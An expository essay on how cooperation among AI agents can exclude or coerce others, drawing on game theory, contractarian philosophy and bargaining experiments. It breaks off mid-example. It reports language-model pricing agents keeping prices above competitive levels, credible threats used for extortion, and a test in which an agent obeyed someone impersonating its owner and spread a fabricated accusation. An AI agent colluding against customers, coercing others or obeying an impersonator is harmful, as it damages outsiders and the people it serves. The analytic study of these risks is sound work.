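# Exclusion and Coercion in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems: How They Arise and How to Prevent Them

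## Cooperation between AI agents and the two harms it can do

Exclusion and coercion are two harms that cooperation between AI agents can cause. Exclusion means leaving an agent or a person out of a cooperative arrangement, either by harming them as outsiders or by denying them entry or a share of the benefits. Coercion means getting something from others by harming them or threatening to. Economists, lawyers and political theorists have long studied both among people, firms and states. In 2020, a group of AI researchers who wanted machines to cooperate better named the two together when describing the harms that might result.

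### Agents, principals and one game

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as booking, bidding, negotiating or writing code, with some independence from the people who started it. In many current agents, a large language model makes the decisions. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

When the agents of two principals meet, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the relationship between each principal and its own agent vertical, and the relationship between the principals horizontal. The difficulty in the vertical relationship is matching the agent's goals to its principal's, while the difficulties in the horizontal one are bargaining, trust and commitment. Success in the vertical relationship does not guarantee success in the horizontal one, as a very small game shows.

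For example, two delivery firms, A and B, might each have an agent that can share its traffic data with the other firm or withhold it. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard simple model of a cooperation problem. If B's agent shares, A's agent gets 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If B's agent withholds, A's agent gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. Withholding is better either way, and the same reasoning holds for B's agent. So both withhold and each firm ends with 1, although each would have got 3 if both had shared. Neither agent has disobeyed its principal or made a mistake.

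The trouble can arise without a sharp clash of interests. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that each supply half of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 for supplying the lower-quality half, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other then gains by dropping even lower. The only equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither gains by changing alone) is 0 and 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless.

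One familiar solution is to repeat the game. Suppose each agent shares until the other withholds, then withholds forever. Let each round count γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. Sharing forever is then worth 3/(1 − γ). Withholding now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Sharing is at least as good whenever γ is ½ or more, so agents that care enough about the future can keep earning 3 per round, because each expects to be punished for withholding.

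Commitment can also produce cooperation, even in a single round. An agent commits when it binds its own future action, and the commitment is credible if others have reason to expect it to follow through. If A's agent credibly commits to share if B's agent shares and withhold otherwise, B's agent gets 3 by sharing and 1 by withholding, so it shares.

### The other terms

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree (both prefer 3 each to 1 each) and partly conflict (each would like the 5). Most situations are also mixed-motive or involve even less conflict. Dafoe and colleagues point out that there are 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two moves and rank the outcomes, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. They add that pure conflict almost disappears once there is a third player, because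 some pair can then usually gain by cooperating, "if only against the third player". Cooperation against a third player raises the problem of exclusion.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, such as moving from a payoff of 1 each to 3 each. An outcome that allows no Pareto improvement lies on the Pareto frontier, and economists call it efficient.

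Two more terms come from bargaining. Suppose a firm's agent wants to buy a cleaned dataset that is worth 80 to the firm and costs the seller 20 to prepare. The firm's own staff could do a rougher job, worth 15 to the firm after costs. That 15 is the firm's outside option, the payoff it gets if it deals with nobody here. The seller's outside option is 0. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the two sides get if bargaining fails, in this case 15 for the firm and 0 for the seller. Any price between 20 and 65 leaves both sides at least as well off as at the disagreement point. At a price of 40, the firm's payoff is 40 and the seller's is 20.

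### Three downsides of cooperative skill

Dafoe and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to argue for a new field, Cooperative AI, which would use AI research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper led to a $15 million foundation for such work, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a web summary of the paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe and colleagues discuss the dangers in a few pages near the end of the paper and sort them into three kinds.

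Cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating set, which is the group that takes part and shares the gains. Greater skill at cooperating helps the members by definition, but the definition does not rule out harm to anyone else. For example, online reputation systems help criminals trust one another, and bidders in an auction can agree to keep the price where it suits them. In the table above, suppose A and B are sellers and "sharing" means keeping prices high. Moving from 1 each to 3 each is still a Pareto improvement for the two sellers, but their customers, whose payoffs are not in the table, pay higher prices. Dafoe and colleagues call this kind of cooperation collusion when it undermines competition that serves the public.

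Cooperative skills can also be used to coerce other agents, which the paper treats as a by-product of learning to cooperate. An agent that understands its partner's needs also understands its weak points, and one that has learned to send messages others believe can send false ones. Commitment is the clearest case, because a device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Hammond, Chan and colleagues give an example in which a credible promise aids extortion. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the files afterwards.

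The third danger is harder to remove by design, because cooperation often depends on coercion and competition. Contracts work partly because the parties accept a penalty for breach, and cooperation in the repeated game above also depended on punishment. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that rivalry between groups has driven much of the growth of cooperation in biological and cultural evolution, and that it may be a good way to train cooperative agents. If so, it may not be possible to train agents to cooperate without also training them to compete. A designer could in principle screen out harm to outsiders, or forbid threats, and keep the rest, but a ban on all coercion might also prevent some of the cooperation that depends on punishment. Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless expect large and widely spread gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm.

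### The classification of 2025

A little over four years later, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a longer catalogue of dangers, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). It sorts failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination is failure between agents with the same goal. In one of the report's own experiments, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. Although both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Miscoordination occurs even within a single organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for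 deploying agents across organisational boundaries, starts with systems governed by one organisation and examines both miscoordination and contagion, the spread of errors or malicious instructions from agent to agent, in that setting.

The 2025 report defines conflict as a failure between agents with different goals, specifically any outcome of a mixed-motive game that does not lie on the Pareto frontier. This broad definition covers wars, lawsuits and overfishing. The report cites a 2024 benchmark in which language models shared fisheries, pastures and the right to pollute. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

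Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group do not want. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

In this scheme, coercion and extortion come under conflict, alongside social dilemmas and military uses, and threats come up again in a chapter on commitment. Exclusion has no heading of its own and is covered in separate places. Some of the harm to outsiders comes under collusion. The closest discussion of agents and people who lack access is a passage on ethics about "agentic inequality", the prospect that those with stronger agents, or more of them, will out-negotiate or exploit those with weaker agents or none.

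Not all exclusion is collusion, though. The report uses "collusion" for settings in which cooperation is undesirable. A group of agents may cooperate on something everyone welcomes, such as pooling data about road accidents, and still do harm by shutting out a newcomer that would gain from joining.

### What a test of efficiency misses

The larger problem is with the definition of conflict, which counts agents with different goals as successful if the outcome is efficient. An outcome can be efficient even when one party gets nothing, or gets only what it was left with after being threatened.

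In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, three of the four outcomes lie on the Pareto frontier, and only mutual withholding, where each agent gets 1, does not. If A shares and B exploits A, A gets 0 and B gets 5. This outcome is efficient because every alternative that helps A leaves B worse off, so it is not a conflict under the 2025 definition.

The test can miss exclusion in a similar way. Suppose agents A and B earn 12 together and take 6 each, and C gets nothing. If letting C in would add 3 to the total, then 6, 6 and 3 is a Pareto improvement, so the test catches the waste. But A and B could also let C in, use its contribution to earn 15, and take 7½ each, and that arrangement is efficient even though C still gets nothing. If C would benefit from a share but adds nothing to the total, then 6, 6 and 0 is already efficient. The test detects only waste, and exclusion can occur without any.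 It also covers only those whose payoffs are counted, and the two sellers' customers were left out.

The firm and the data seller can also illustrate coercion. Suppose the seller's agent can lock the firm's customer records at no cost to itself, which would cost the firm 40, and commits to doing so unless the firm pays 90 for the data. Refusing now leaves the firm with 15 − 40 = −25, while paying leaves it with 80 − 90 = −10, so it pays. The firm ends up 25 below its outside option, and the seller gets a payoff of 70. The two payoffs still add up to 60, the most this trade can yield, so no other outcome could make the firm better off without making the seller worse off. The threat lowered the firm's side of the disagreement point from 15 to −25, and the seller's agent didn't have to carry it out because the firm paid.

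If the firm had refused and the seller had locked the records, the result would have been −25 and 0, which is far inside the frontier and so counts as a conflict under the definition. Listing coercion under conflict therefore fits threats that fail. If a population of agents were so good at extortion that their victims always paid, none of that extortion would count as conflict on this measure.

Efficiency is still worth measuring, because a test of fairness alone can miss waste. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) illustrates this with an allocation that gives everyone nothing, so nobody envies anybody but all the goods are wasted. Researchers in fair division therefore look for allocations that are both fair and efficient.

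Deals between language-model agents can be efficient without being fair. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) had models bargain as buyers and sellers over 160 tasks and plotted how much of the possible gain each side took. A deal counted as efficient if it fell on or very near the frontier. It also counted as fair if the product of the two sides' shares reached 0.20, a lenient standard that a split of roughly 72 to 28 passes. The Claude model in the study reached the frontier most often, in 21.2% of cases, but its deals were both efficient and fair in only 8.5%. GPT-5.4 reached the frontier in 14.5% of cases and managed both in 8.1%, so Claude's clear lead in efficiency nearly disappears when deals must also be fair. A lopsided deal doesn't prove that one side threatened the other, and a two-party sale has no third agent to exclude. But scoring these models on efficiency alone would miss most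 of what makes a bargain good or bad for the weaker side.

Language models may lean the same way when they divide things up. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models asked to allocate goods mostly chose efficient allocations even where the payoffs were very unequal, which the human respondents did not. Many of the models' allocations were also envy-free, meaning that no recipient would have preferred another's bundle, so it would be too strong to call the models indifferent to fairness. They rarely equalised the payoffs, but in all but one of the test problems doing so would have meant giving up some efficiency.

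## What counts as exclusion

Exclusion takes two forms. In one, cooperation harms outsiders, as when sellers keep prices high together and customers pay more. Dafoe and colleagues also give the example of rent seeking, in which people work together to move wealth from the rest of society to themselves without producing anything more. In the other form, the members of an arrangement refuse entry to an agent that would gain from joining, or let it in but give it no share of the benefits. The excluded agent may be no worse off than before, but it misses a benefit it could have had.

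Exclusion can mean missing the benefits of others' cooperation or being harmed by it, and the two often occur together. If two delivery firms pool their traffic data and turn a third away, the third misses the benefit of the pool and may also lose customers to its faster rivals. Distinguishing the two forms is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, letting another seller into a price-fixing group helps that seller, but customers still pay the high price.

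Neither form requires ill will. Dafoe and colleagues treat harm to outsiders as a second-order effect of members cooperating for their own benefit. Some coalitions do form to gain at a third party's expense, but the third party loses as much whether or not the coalition intended the harm.

### Collusion, partner choice, discrimination and expulsion

Most collusion, as Hammond and colleagues define it, is also exclusion, because suppressing competition usually harms someone else. But if two sellers agree to raise prices and then lose all their customers to a third, their collusion harms only themselves, so it isn't exclusion. Conversely, the road-accident pool that shuts out a newcomer is exclusion without collusion.

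Choosing one partner means turning down others, and not every such refusal is exclusion. It depends on how much more the rejected agent would have gained from joining than from its best alternative. If it could earn 10 with the partner that refused it and 10 with another, it loses nothing. If its best alternative is worth 2, it loses 8. Refusal therefore becomes more exclusionary as the alternatives get worse. This can happen when one group controls something that has no substitute, or when many agents consult the same blacklist and all refuse the same applicant.

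An agent discriminates if it treats other agents differently because of something irrelevant to the cooperation, such as which company built them. If it refuses to deal with them for that reason, and they would have gained from the deal, it also excludes them. If it deals with them but charges them 5% more, it discriminates without excluding them, unless the surcharge cancels out their whole gain. A group can also exclude without discriminating, for example if it has five places for six equally good applicants and draws lots to decide which one to leave out.

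Removing a rule-breaker counts as exclusion whenever the rule-breaker would gain from staying, which it usually would. That doesn't make the removal wrong. Groups often sustain cooperation by expelling free riders, and an agent that abused its place may have no complaint about losing it. But if members use the threat of expulsion to extract payment from an agent that has followed the rules, they are coercing it.

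### The dispute over the baseline

Whether outsiders have a complaint depends on the baseline we compare their situation with. The baseline could be what they would have if the members did not cooperate at all, what they would have with a fair share, or what they were entitled to. *Contemporary Political Theory* (Farrelly, 2004) reprints work by philosophers whose views correspond roughly to these baselines.

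David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) comes closest to the no-cooperation baseline. Its "proviso" forbids people to improve their own position through dealings that worsen someone else's, so that nobody starts bargaining worse off than they would be with no interaction at all. John Rawls defended a version of the fair share in which economic inequalities must, among other conditions, bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls meant this for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a single arrangement stretches it. Robert Nozick judged what people hold by its history, arguing that they are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received through just transfers, however unequal the result.

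Verdicts on what counts as exclusion can differ widely, as the following example shows. Three delivery firms, A, B and C, each earn 10 if none of them shares data and 13 if all three share on equal terms. A and B form a pool without C. In one case, they use only data from their own vans and win some of C's customers by delivering faster, so C earns 8. In another, they expand into a new district and C still earns 10, but they have copied data from C's vans, for which they owe C a fee of 2.

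| Baseline | C loses customers and earns 8 | A and B copy C's data and C earns 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation (10) | C is 2 worse off | C has lost nothing |
| Fair share, taken as equal terms (13) | C is 5 short | C is 3 short |
| Entitlement | C has no complaint, since it had no right to keep its customers | C is 2 short of the 12 it was due |

The no-cooperation and entitlement baselines give opposite answers in both cases, and C has a complaint in both if it deserves a fair share.

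A bare refusal of entry never counts as a loss against the no-cooperation baseline, because an outsider whom the members ignore has what it would have had if they had never cooperated. Anyone who accepts only this baseline must therefore hold that refusing entry wrongs nobody, however much the newcomer would have gained. The baseline is attractive because it needs no theory of fairness. If the baseline is instead a fair share, someone has to decide what is fair, and equal terms would give 13 even to a firm that brought useless data. Entitlements are easier to establish where the rules are clear, but the members may have written those rules.

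It is therefore best to first establish the facts of who bears a burden and who would gain from joining, and to state the baseline when making a judgement.

### Pricing algorithms

The best evidence on algorithms that raise prices together comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from behaviour. According to Clark and Ershov's (2023) summary of the study, published under the same title, the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals, crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met the test. Adopters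 may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for the brand's own decision to support adoption, for example by subsidising the cost.

Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% overall, but only at stations with local competitors. This is the most informative result, because stations without a rival should have profited too if the software had merely estimated demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, reaching almost 40% above those in markets where none did. (The 28% that Hammond and colleagues cite comes from an earlier version of the study.) Once all had adopted, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a rise. The test for adoption relies partly on quick reactions but not on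 this asymmetry, which resembles the punishment that sustains cooperation in a repeated game. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software firm behaved anticompetitively.

Language-model agents can also keep prices above the competitive level, at least in simulated markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on the DeepSeek-R1 model set prices over many rounds. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but was not told how demand worked, and its prompt specified how far ahead to look. Two patient agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, and their written reasoning stressed avoiding price wars. Two short-sighted agents priced competitively. The markup fell to 10% when one agent was patient and the other short-sighted, and to 7% when one had less access to data about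 its rival. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

The number of sellers had a less regular effect. Three patient agents reached 36%, four reached 11% and five reached 3%. Customers did worse with three sellers than with two, so a larger cooperating group doesn't always do less harm to those outside it.

The customers in these markets bear a cost, so this is exclusion in the first form. Whether they are worse off than under "no cooperation" depends on what that means. The sensible comparison is with stations that compete, and drivers are worse off than they would be then. If it means no dealings at all, as in Gauthier's proviso, drivers have no complaint, because they are better off with expensive petrol than with none. Drivers also may not lose relative to an entitlement baseline set by current law. Clark and Ershov note that a firm that adopts such software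 on its own initiative breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions, because authorities look for explicit communication between competitors.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" in *How language model agents reshape price competition* because it has a specific legal meaning. In their simulations, agents that set a price every round after seeing their rivals' past prices could keep prices high, which makes customers pay more whether or not the conduct legally counts as collusion. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only periodically moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves.

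### An honest agent and a cheat

Reputation lets agents cooperate with partners they will never meet again, and it also lets them exclude others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which agents meet in random pairs and one can help the other. If the giver helps, it loses c and the receiver gains a larger amount, b. The giver becomes a receiver in the next round, with a different partner. After each meeting, the receiver tells everyone how the giver behaved, and agents help only those who have never refused help.

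A giver who helps loses c now and receives a benefit b in the next round, which is worth γb now, where γ is the weight the giver puts on the next round. A giver who refuses keeps c but gets no help from then on. Helping is therefore worthwhile if γ ≥ c/b. If c = 1, b = 4 and γ = 0.9, giving once and then receiving once is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. This cycle repeats every two rounds, so good standing is worth 2.6/(1 − 0.9²), or about 13.7, over an unlimited future.

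Suppose a false report puts an honest agent on the blacklist. Nobody helps it again, so it has no reason to help anyone, and it earns 0 instead of 13.7. A proven cheat on the same list also earns 0 from then on. Both are outside an arrangement that would benefit them, though neither is worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated.

If the baseline is what an agent is entitled to under the community's own rule, only the honest agent has a complaint, because it has earned help by never refusing it. A fair-share baseline would probably also favour the honest agent, although one might think that shutting a cheat out forever for a single refusal is too harsh. If the members did more than withhold help, for example by sabotaging the cheat's dealings with strangers, the cheat would be worse off than with no cooperation at all and would have a complaint even under the least demanding baseline.

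When Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on language-model agents, the agents identified persistent defectors through gossip and gradually shut them out. They also coped with untruthful gossip, because they could check public messages against their own experience. This check probably protects newcomers least, since few others have met them. An accusation may also come from outside the group. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester posing as an agent's owner made up a serious accusation against a named person, and the agent agreed to ban the person and emailed the claim to its whole mailing list.

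### Beings with nothing to offer

An honest agent on a blacklist could help others if they let it. Some people and animals, however, would benefit from a share of what others produce but could add nothing to it. They are like the third party in an efficient division of 6, 6 and 0, who can gain only if someone else gets less. Gauthier's theory has the harsh implication that morality does not protect them, because it bases moral constraints on mutual benefit.

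Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to accept moral limits on what they do. The reason is mutual advantage, since people who can trust one another to keep to these limits get gains from cooperation that others miss. To divide the gains, Gauthier measures each party's stake as the gap between the least it might accept and the most it could get before the others would rather leave it out. A fair bargain minimizes the largest proportion of its stake that any party must concede. If A and B can earn 12 together and nothing apart, each has a stake of 12, and a split of 6 each means that both concede half. A third party, C, adds nothing, so the others would rather leave it out than give it anything, which means its stake is 0 and it has no claim on the 12.

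C also loses the protection of the proviso, which has no force among beings who cannot hope to gain from one another. Gauthier acknowledges that among unequals "one party may benefit most by coercing the other", and his theory gives that party no reason to refrain. His main human example is people with disabilities whose care costs more than they could ever produce. The theory excludes them because they bring the others no gain, not because they are unable to sign a contract. As Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism*, the agreement in modern theories of this kind is purely hypothetical, so nobody has to give express consent.

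The underlying claim, which Allen Buchanan calls the reciprocity thesis, is that only those who contribute, or could contribute, to a cooperative surplus have rights to social resources. One of Buchanan's objections is that if all moral rights depend on contribution, as Gauthier believed, then using non-contributors in pain experiments violates none of their rights. A committed contractarian could accept that conclusion, since Gauthier set out to find which duties reason supports, even if the answer was unwelcome.

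Buchanan's other objection is harder to answer because it concerns a gap within the theory. Whether someone can contribute depends on which scheme of cooperation a society adopts. A person with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may count as incompetent where work depends on written contracts, but face no serious handicap in a hunter-gatherer society. People choose between such schemes, within limits, and the more capable may prefer a complicated one because they gain more from it and it keeps others from getting in their way. Gauthier's test can't judge that choice because it takes the list of contributors as given. Similarly, if traders move to a market that only AI agents can use, a person without an agent who had plenty to offer before may have nothing to offer there.

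Buchanan does not deny that contributors may have a special claim to what they produce. In a voluntary venture, A and B might deserve most of their 12 because they earned it, while C still has a claim to some minimum because of its needs. This position keeps the plausible part of reciprocity without concluding that those who cannot contribute are owed nothing.

Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* extends the criticism to people with disabilities, people in other countries and nonhuman animals. She argues that social contract theories treat two separate questions as one: who designs the principles of justice, and whom the principles are for. Even if only those able to bargain can design the principles, it does not follow that the principles should cover only them. The criticism also applies to Rawls, who set out to justify fair terms but developed them for a society of fully cooperating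 members.

Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that contractarianism can be more generous, supporting equal standing for human persons in some respects and decent treatment for many animals, while still allowing some beings more standing than others. Even if Cohen is right, a definition of exclusion should not settle the dispute with Gauthier in advance. If only those who could add to the total counted as excluded, C could not be excluded, and Gauthier would be right by definition. If any outsider who would gain from a share counts as excluded, C is excluded, and whether C has a complaint is still open to dispute.

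## Why coalitions leave some agents out

Self-interested agents have an obvious reason not to share with an agent that adds nothing. They may also leave out an agent that would increase the total, if the share it would take is larger than the amount it would add. They can do this without disliking the agent or making a mistake.

### Three shops and a bulk discount

Suppose shops A, B and C each use an agent to order stock. Any two shops that combine their orders save 300, all three together save 360, and a shop that orders alone saves nothing. Each agent tries to save as much as possible for its own shop, and the agents can make binding agreements about how to split the savings.

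The value of a coalition is the total its members can obtain by working together. Here the value is 0 for a single shop, 300 for any pair, and 360 for all three.

An equal split among all three shops gives each 120, while an equal split between two gives each 150. So A and B each gain 30 by leaving C out, and C misses out on 120. Leaving C out lowers the total savings by 60, but C's equal share would be 120, so the other 60 would have to come from A and B.

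C can respond by offering A a better deal, such as 160 for A and 140 for itself. That leaves B with nothing, so B can offer C 150, which gives A a reason to make a new offer. This competition changes which shop is left out, but one shop is always left out.

### The core and the Shapley value

The core is the set of divisions that no group of agents could improve on by leaving and working on its own. Let a, b and c be the shops' shares of the 360. No pair will want to leave if each pair already gets the 300 it could save without the third shop:

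a + b ≥ 300, a + c ≥ 300 and b + c ≥ 300.

Adding the three conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 900, so the total must be at least 450. The shops have only 360, so the core is empty. For any division the three agree on, some pair can do better on its own. If the total were exactly 450, the only division in the core would be 150 each. The third shop therefore has to add at least 150, as much as each member of a pair already gets, for an agreement among all three to be stable.

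The Shapley value is a different way to divide the total. It gives each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join. The first shop to join adds 0, the second adds 300 and the third adds 60. Each shop is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each gets (0 + 300 + 60)/3 = 120. According to *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

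- It divides the whole total.
- It gives equal shares to agents that contribute equally.
- Adding an agent that contributes nothing does not change the other agents' shares.
- If every coalition's value is the sum of its values in two separate games, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in those games.

The Shapley value is arguably fair, but it isn't stable here, since A and B can leave and get 150 each. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the Shapley value depends on what an agent contributes on average, while stability depends on what it can insist on.

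A stable agreement doesn't have to include everyone. If A and B can earn 12 by themselves and C adds nothing, the core is not empty, but every division in it gives C nothing. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) shows that in games where a coalition gets either the whole prize or none of it, the core is empty unless some players are indispensable, in which case those players take everything.

### When the outsider also loses

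So far C has only missed out on savings. Suppose A and B also use their discount to cut prices, which reduces C's profit by 90.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three, equal split | 120 | 120 | 120 | 360 |
| A and B only, no effect on C | 150 | 150 | 0 | 300 |
| A and B only, C loses 90 | 150 | 150 | −90 | 210 |

Exclusion now wastes 150 instead of 60, and C is worse off than if nobody had cooperated, so it has a complaint even under the least demanding baseline. A and B still get 150 each, and a stable agreement among all three still requires a total of 450. A and B would have the same reason to pair up even if C lost 310, which would leave the three shops together worse off than with no cooperation.

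Some models of coalitions leave this harm out. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) defines a characteristic function game as one in which a coalition's value depends only on its own members. In such a game, a shop on its own has the same value whatever the other two do. To represent C's loss, we need a partition function game, in which a coalition's value can also depend on which other coalitions have formed.

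### Letting the outsider in later

The shops may still recover the lost savings. Once A and B have a binding agreement, they can invite C to join for any share below 60, and all three gain. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) studies a process in which players can extend or cancel agreements, and proves that three players will almost surely reach an agreement that includes everyone, and will then keep it, however patient they are.

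A shop that joins late gets less, though, because in Heitzig's model the parties to a new agreement divide only the extra gains it creates. If the shops divide the extra 60 equally, A and B get 170 each and C gets 20. C would have received 120 under an equal split from the start.

If an agreement between A and B leaves C with −90, including C raises the total payoff from 210 to 360. Dividing the extra 150 equally among the three gives A and B 200 each and C −40. C would sign because −40 is better than −90, but it would have been better off if nobody had cooperated. Since all three belong to the agreement, counting its members would suggest that nobody was excluded.

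With more than three players, some may prefer to keep the agreement small. Heitzig gives the example of a large seller of emission permits that does better in a carbon market without one of its competitors. Heitzig proves that everyone ends up in the agreement if every player prefers any all-inclusive agreement to any smaller one. Otherwise, it is an open question whether the process could go on forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever. Heitzig also points out that automated negotiators can meet again within seconds. They then lose very little by delaying, which makes it easier to hold out for a better share.

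### Buying just enough votes

Agents can also be left out when a group is dividing a fixed sum and excluding them loses no savings. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, modelled a legislature that divides a sum by vote. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and everyone votes on it. If it fails, a proposer is again chosen at random, and this continues until a proposal passes.

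Suppose there are five players, a proposal needs three votes, and the players lose nothing by waiting. Before anyone knows who will propose, all five are in the same position, so each expects a fifth of the total, or 0.2. A player that votes a proposal down can expect 0.2 from the next round, so it will accept any offer of at least 0.2. The proposer needs two votes besides its own, so it offers 0.2 to two players and nothing to the other two, and keeps 0.6.

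These numbers are consistent. A player has a one-in-five chance of proposing and getting 0.6. Otherwise, it has an even chance of being one of the two partners who get 0.2. Its expected payoff is therefore (1/5 × 0.6) + (4/5 × 1/2 × 0.2) = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2, as we assumed.

For n players and q required votes, each partner gets δ/n and the proposer keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n, where δ is the value today of getting 1 in the next round. With five players, all five votes required and δ = 1, everyone gets 0.2. The formula assumes that players ignore what happened in earlier rounds. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey, explains that without this assumption, a large enough group of patient players could settle on any division.

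The outcome is efficient because the five payoffs add up to the whole sum, even though two players get nothing. The proposer in the model picks its partners at random, so it doesn't exclude those two out of hostility. If some players would accept a smaller share in return for their votes, it picks the ones who would accept the least. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) describes the skilled negotiator in this theory as one who keeps the coalition small and looks for weak partners. An agent with good prospects in later rounds may therefore be left out because it would demand too large a share.

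In the three-shop example, if chance picks the proposer and only pairs form, each shop can expect 100 on average. Adding a third shop would bring in 60 but cost the proposer 100, so the proposer pays one partner 100, keeps 200 and leaves the other shop with nothing. If the total for all three were V, a third shop would add V − 300 and expect V/3. The proposer is sure to include everyone only once V reaches 450, which is also the threshold for the core.

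*Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) studies a general version of this model and proves that three players under majority rule have only one set of expected payoffs if they always agree immediately.

### What people do

People often behave roughly this way. Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021), in *Equal division among the few*, tested a game very similar to the one with the shops. Three players could divide 300 points, any two could divide 260, and a player alone got nothing. About 78% of the agreements left one player out.

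In another version, everyone got 100 extra points whatever happened, so the outsider got 100 instead of nothing. The share of agreements between two players rose to about 95%. Funaki and colleagues suggest this was because players felt less guilty about leaving someone out. Players also left someone out more often with practice. In the first round of the original version, agreements among all three players were more common than agreements between two, but by the second round this had reversed. The members of a pair usually split their points equally, so they treated each other fairly even as they left the third player with nothing.

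*Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game* (Okada and Riedl, 1999) reports an earlier experiment with a different bargaining procedure, in which between a sixth and almost a third of the participants were left out of coalitions. A third is the most that can be left out when pairs form in groups of three, since each pair excludes one person.

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2002) tested Baron and Ferejohn's model with groups of five dividing $25. The sum shrank by a fifth after each failed vote, so in theory the proposer should keep $17, give two partners $4 each, and give the other two members nothing. In the groups that voted on each proposal without amendments, 65% of the proposals in the last five elections gave two members no more than $2 between them. But proposers kept only $9 to $10 on average. The model predicted that two members would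 get almost nothing much more accurately than it predicted the proposer's share.

Letting players talk can make outcomes under majority rule more unequal. In experiments covered by *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, players competed for a place in the coalition by privately telling the proposer the lowest share they would accept. Proposers took the lowest offers and kept more for themselves. When a proposal needed every vote, players mostly talked in public about fairness, and the results were more equal. This may matter for language-model agents, which negotiate by exchanging messages.

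Majority rule doesn't always lead to exclusion, however. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,234 human participants in which any two of three players could decide how to divide 12 points. Even so, 57.8% of the agreements included all three. Players labelled as AI were included in somewhat fewer agreements than players labelled as human. The same three people stayed together for ten rounds, whereas Funaki and colleagues formed new groups after every round. Players may be more reluctant to leave out someone they will have to bargain with again, but the two experiments differ too much to establish that.

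### Learning agents in 2020

In 2020, DeepMind researchers published two studies of coalitions among agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in response to rewards. The agents were small neural networks trained on a single type of game, so the results are better evidence of what agents learn from the incentives than of how current language models behave.

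In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied games with a fixed total payoff, in which two players can gain only at the expense of others. The two may fail to form an alliance because each could betray the other or fears betrayal. Hughes and colleagues found this problem in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, for at least one fixed strategy of the third player.

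They then trained agents on a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and, on each turn, gives one of them to another player or throws it away. When the starting chips run out, whoever holds the most chips wins, and tied winners split a prize of 1 equally. If everyone throws chips away, all three tie and get 1/3 each. If two players exchange chips, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing.

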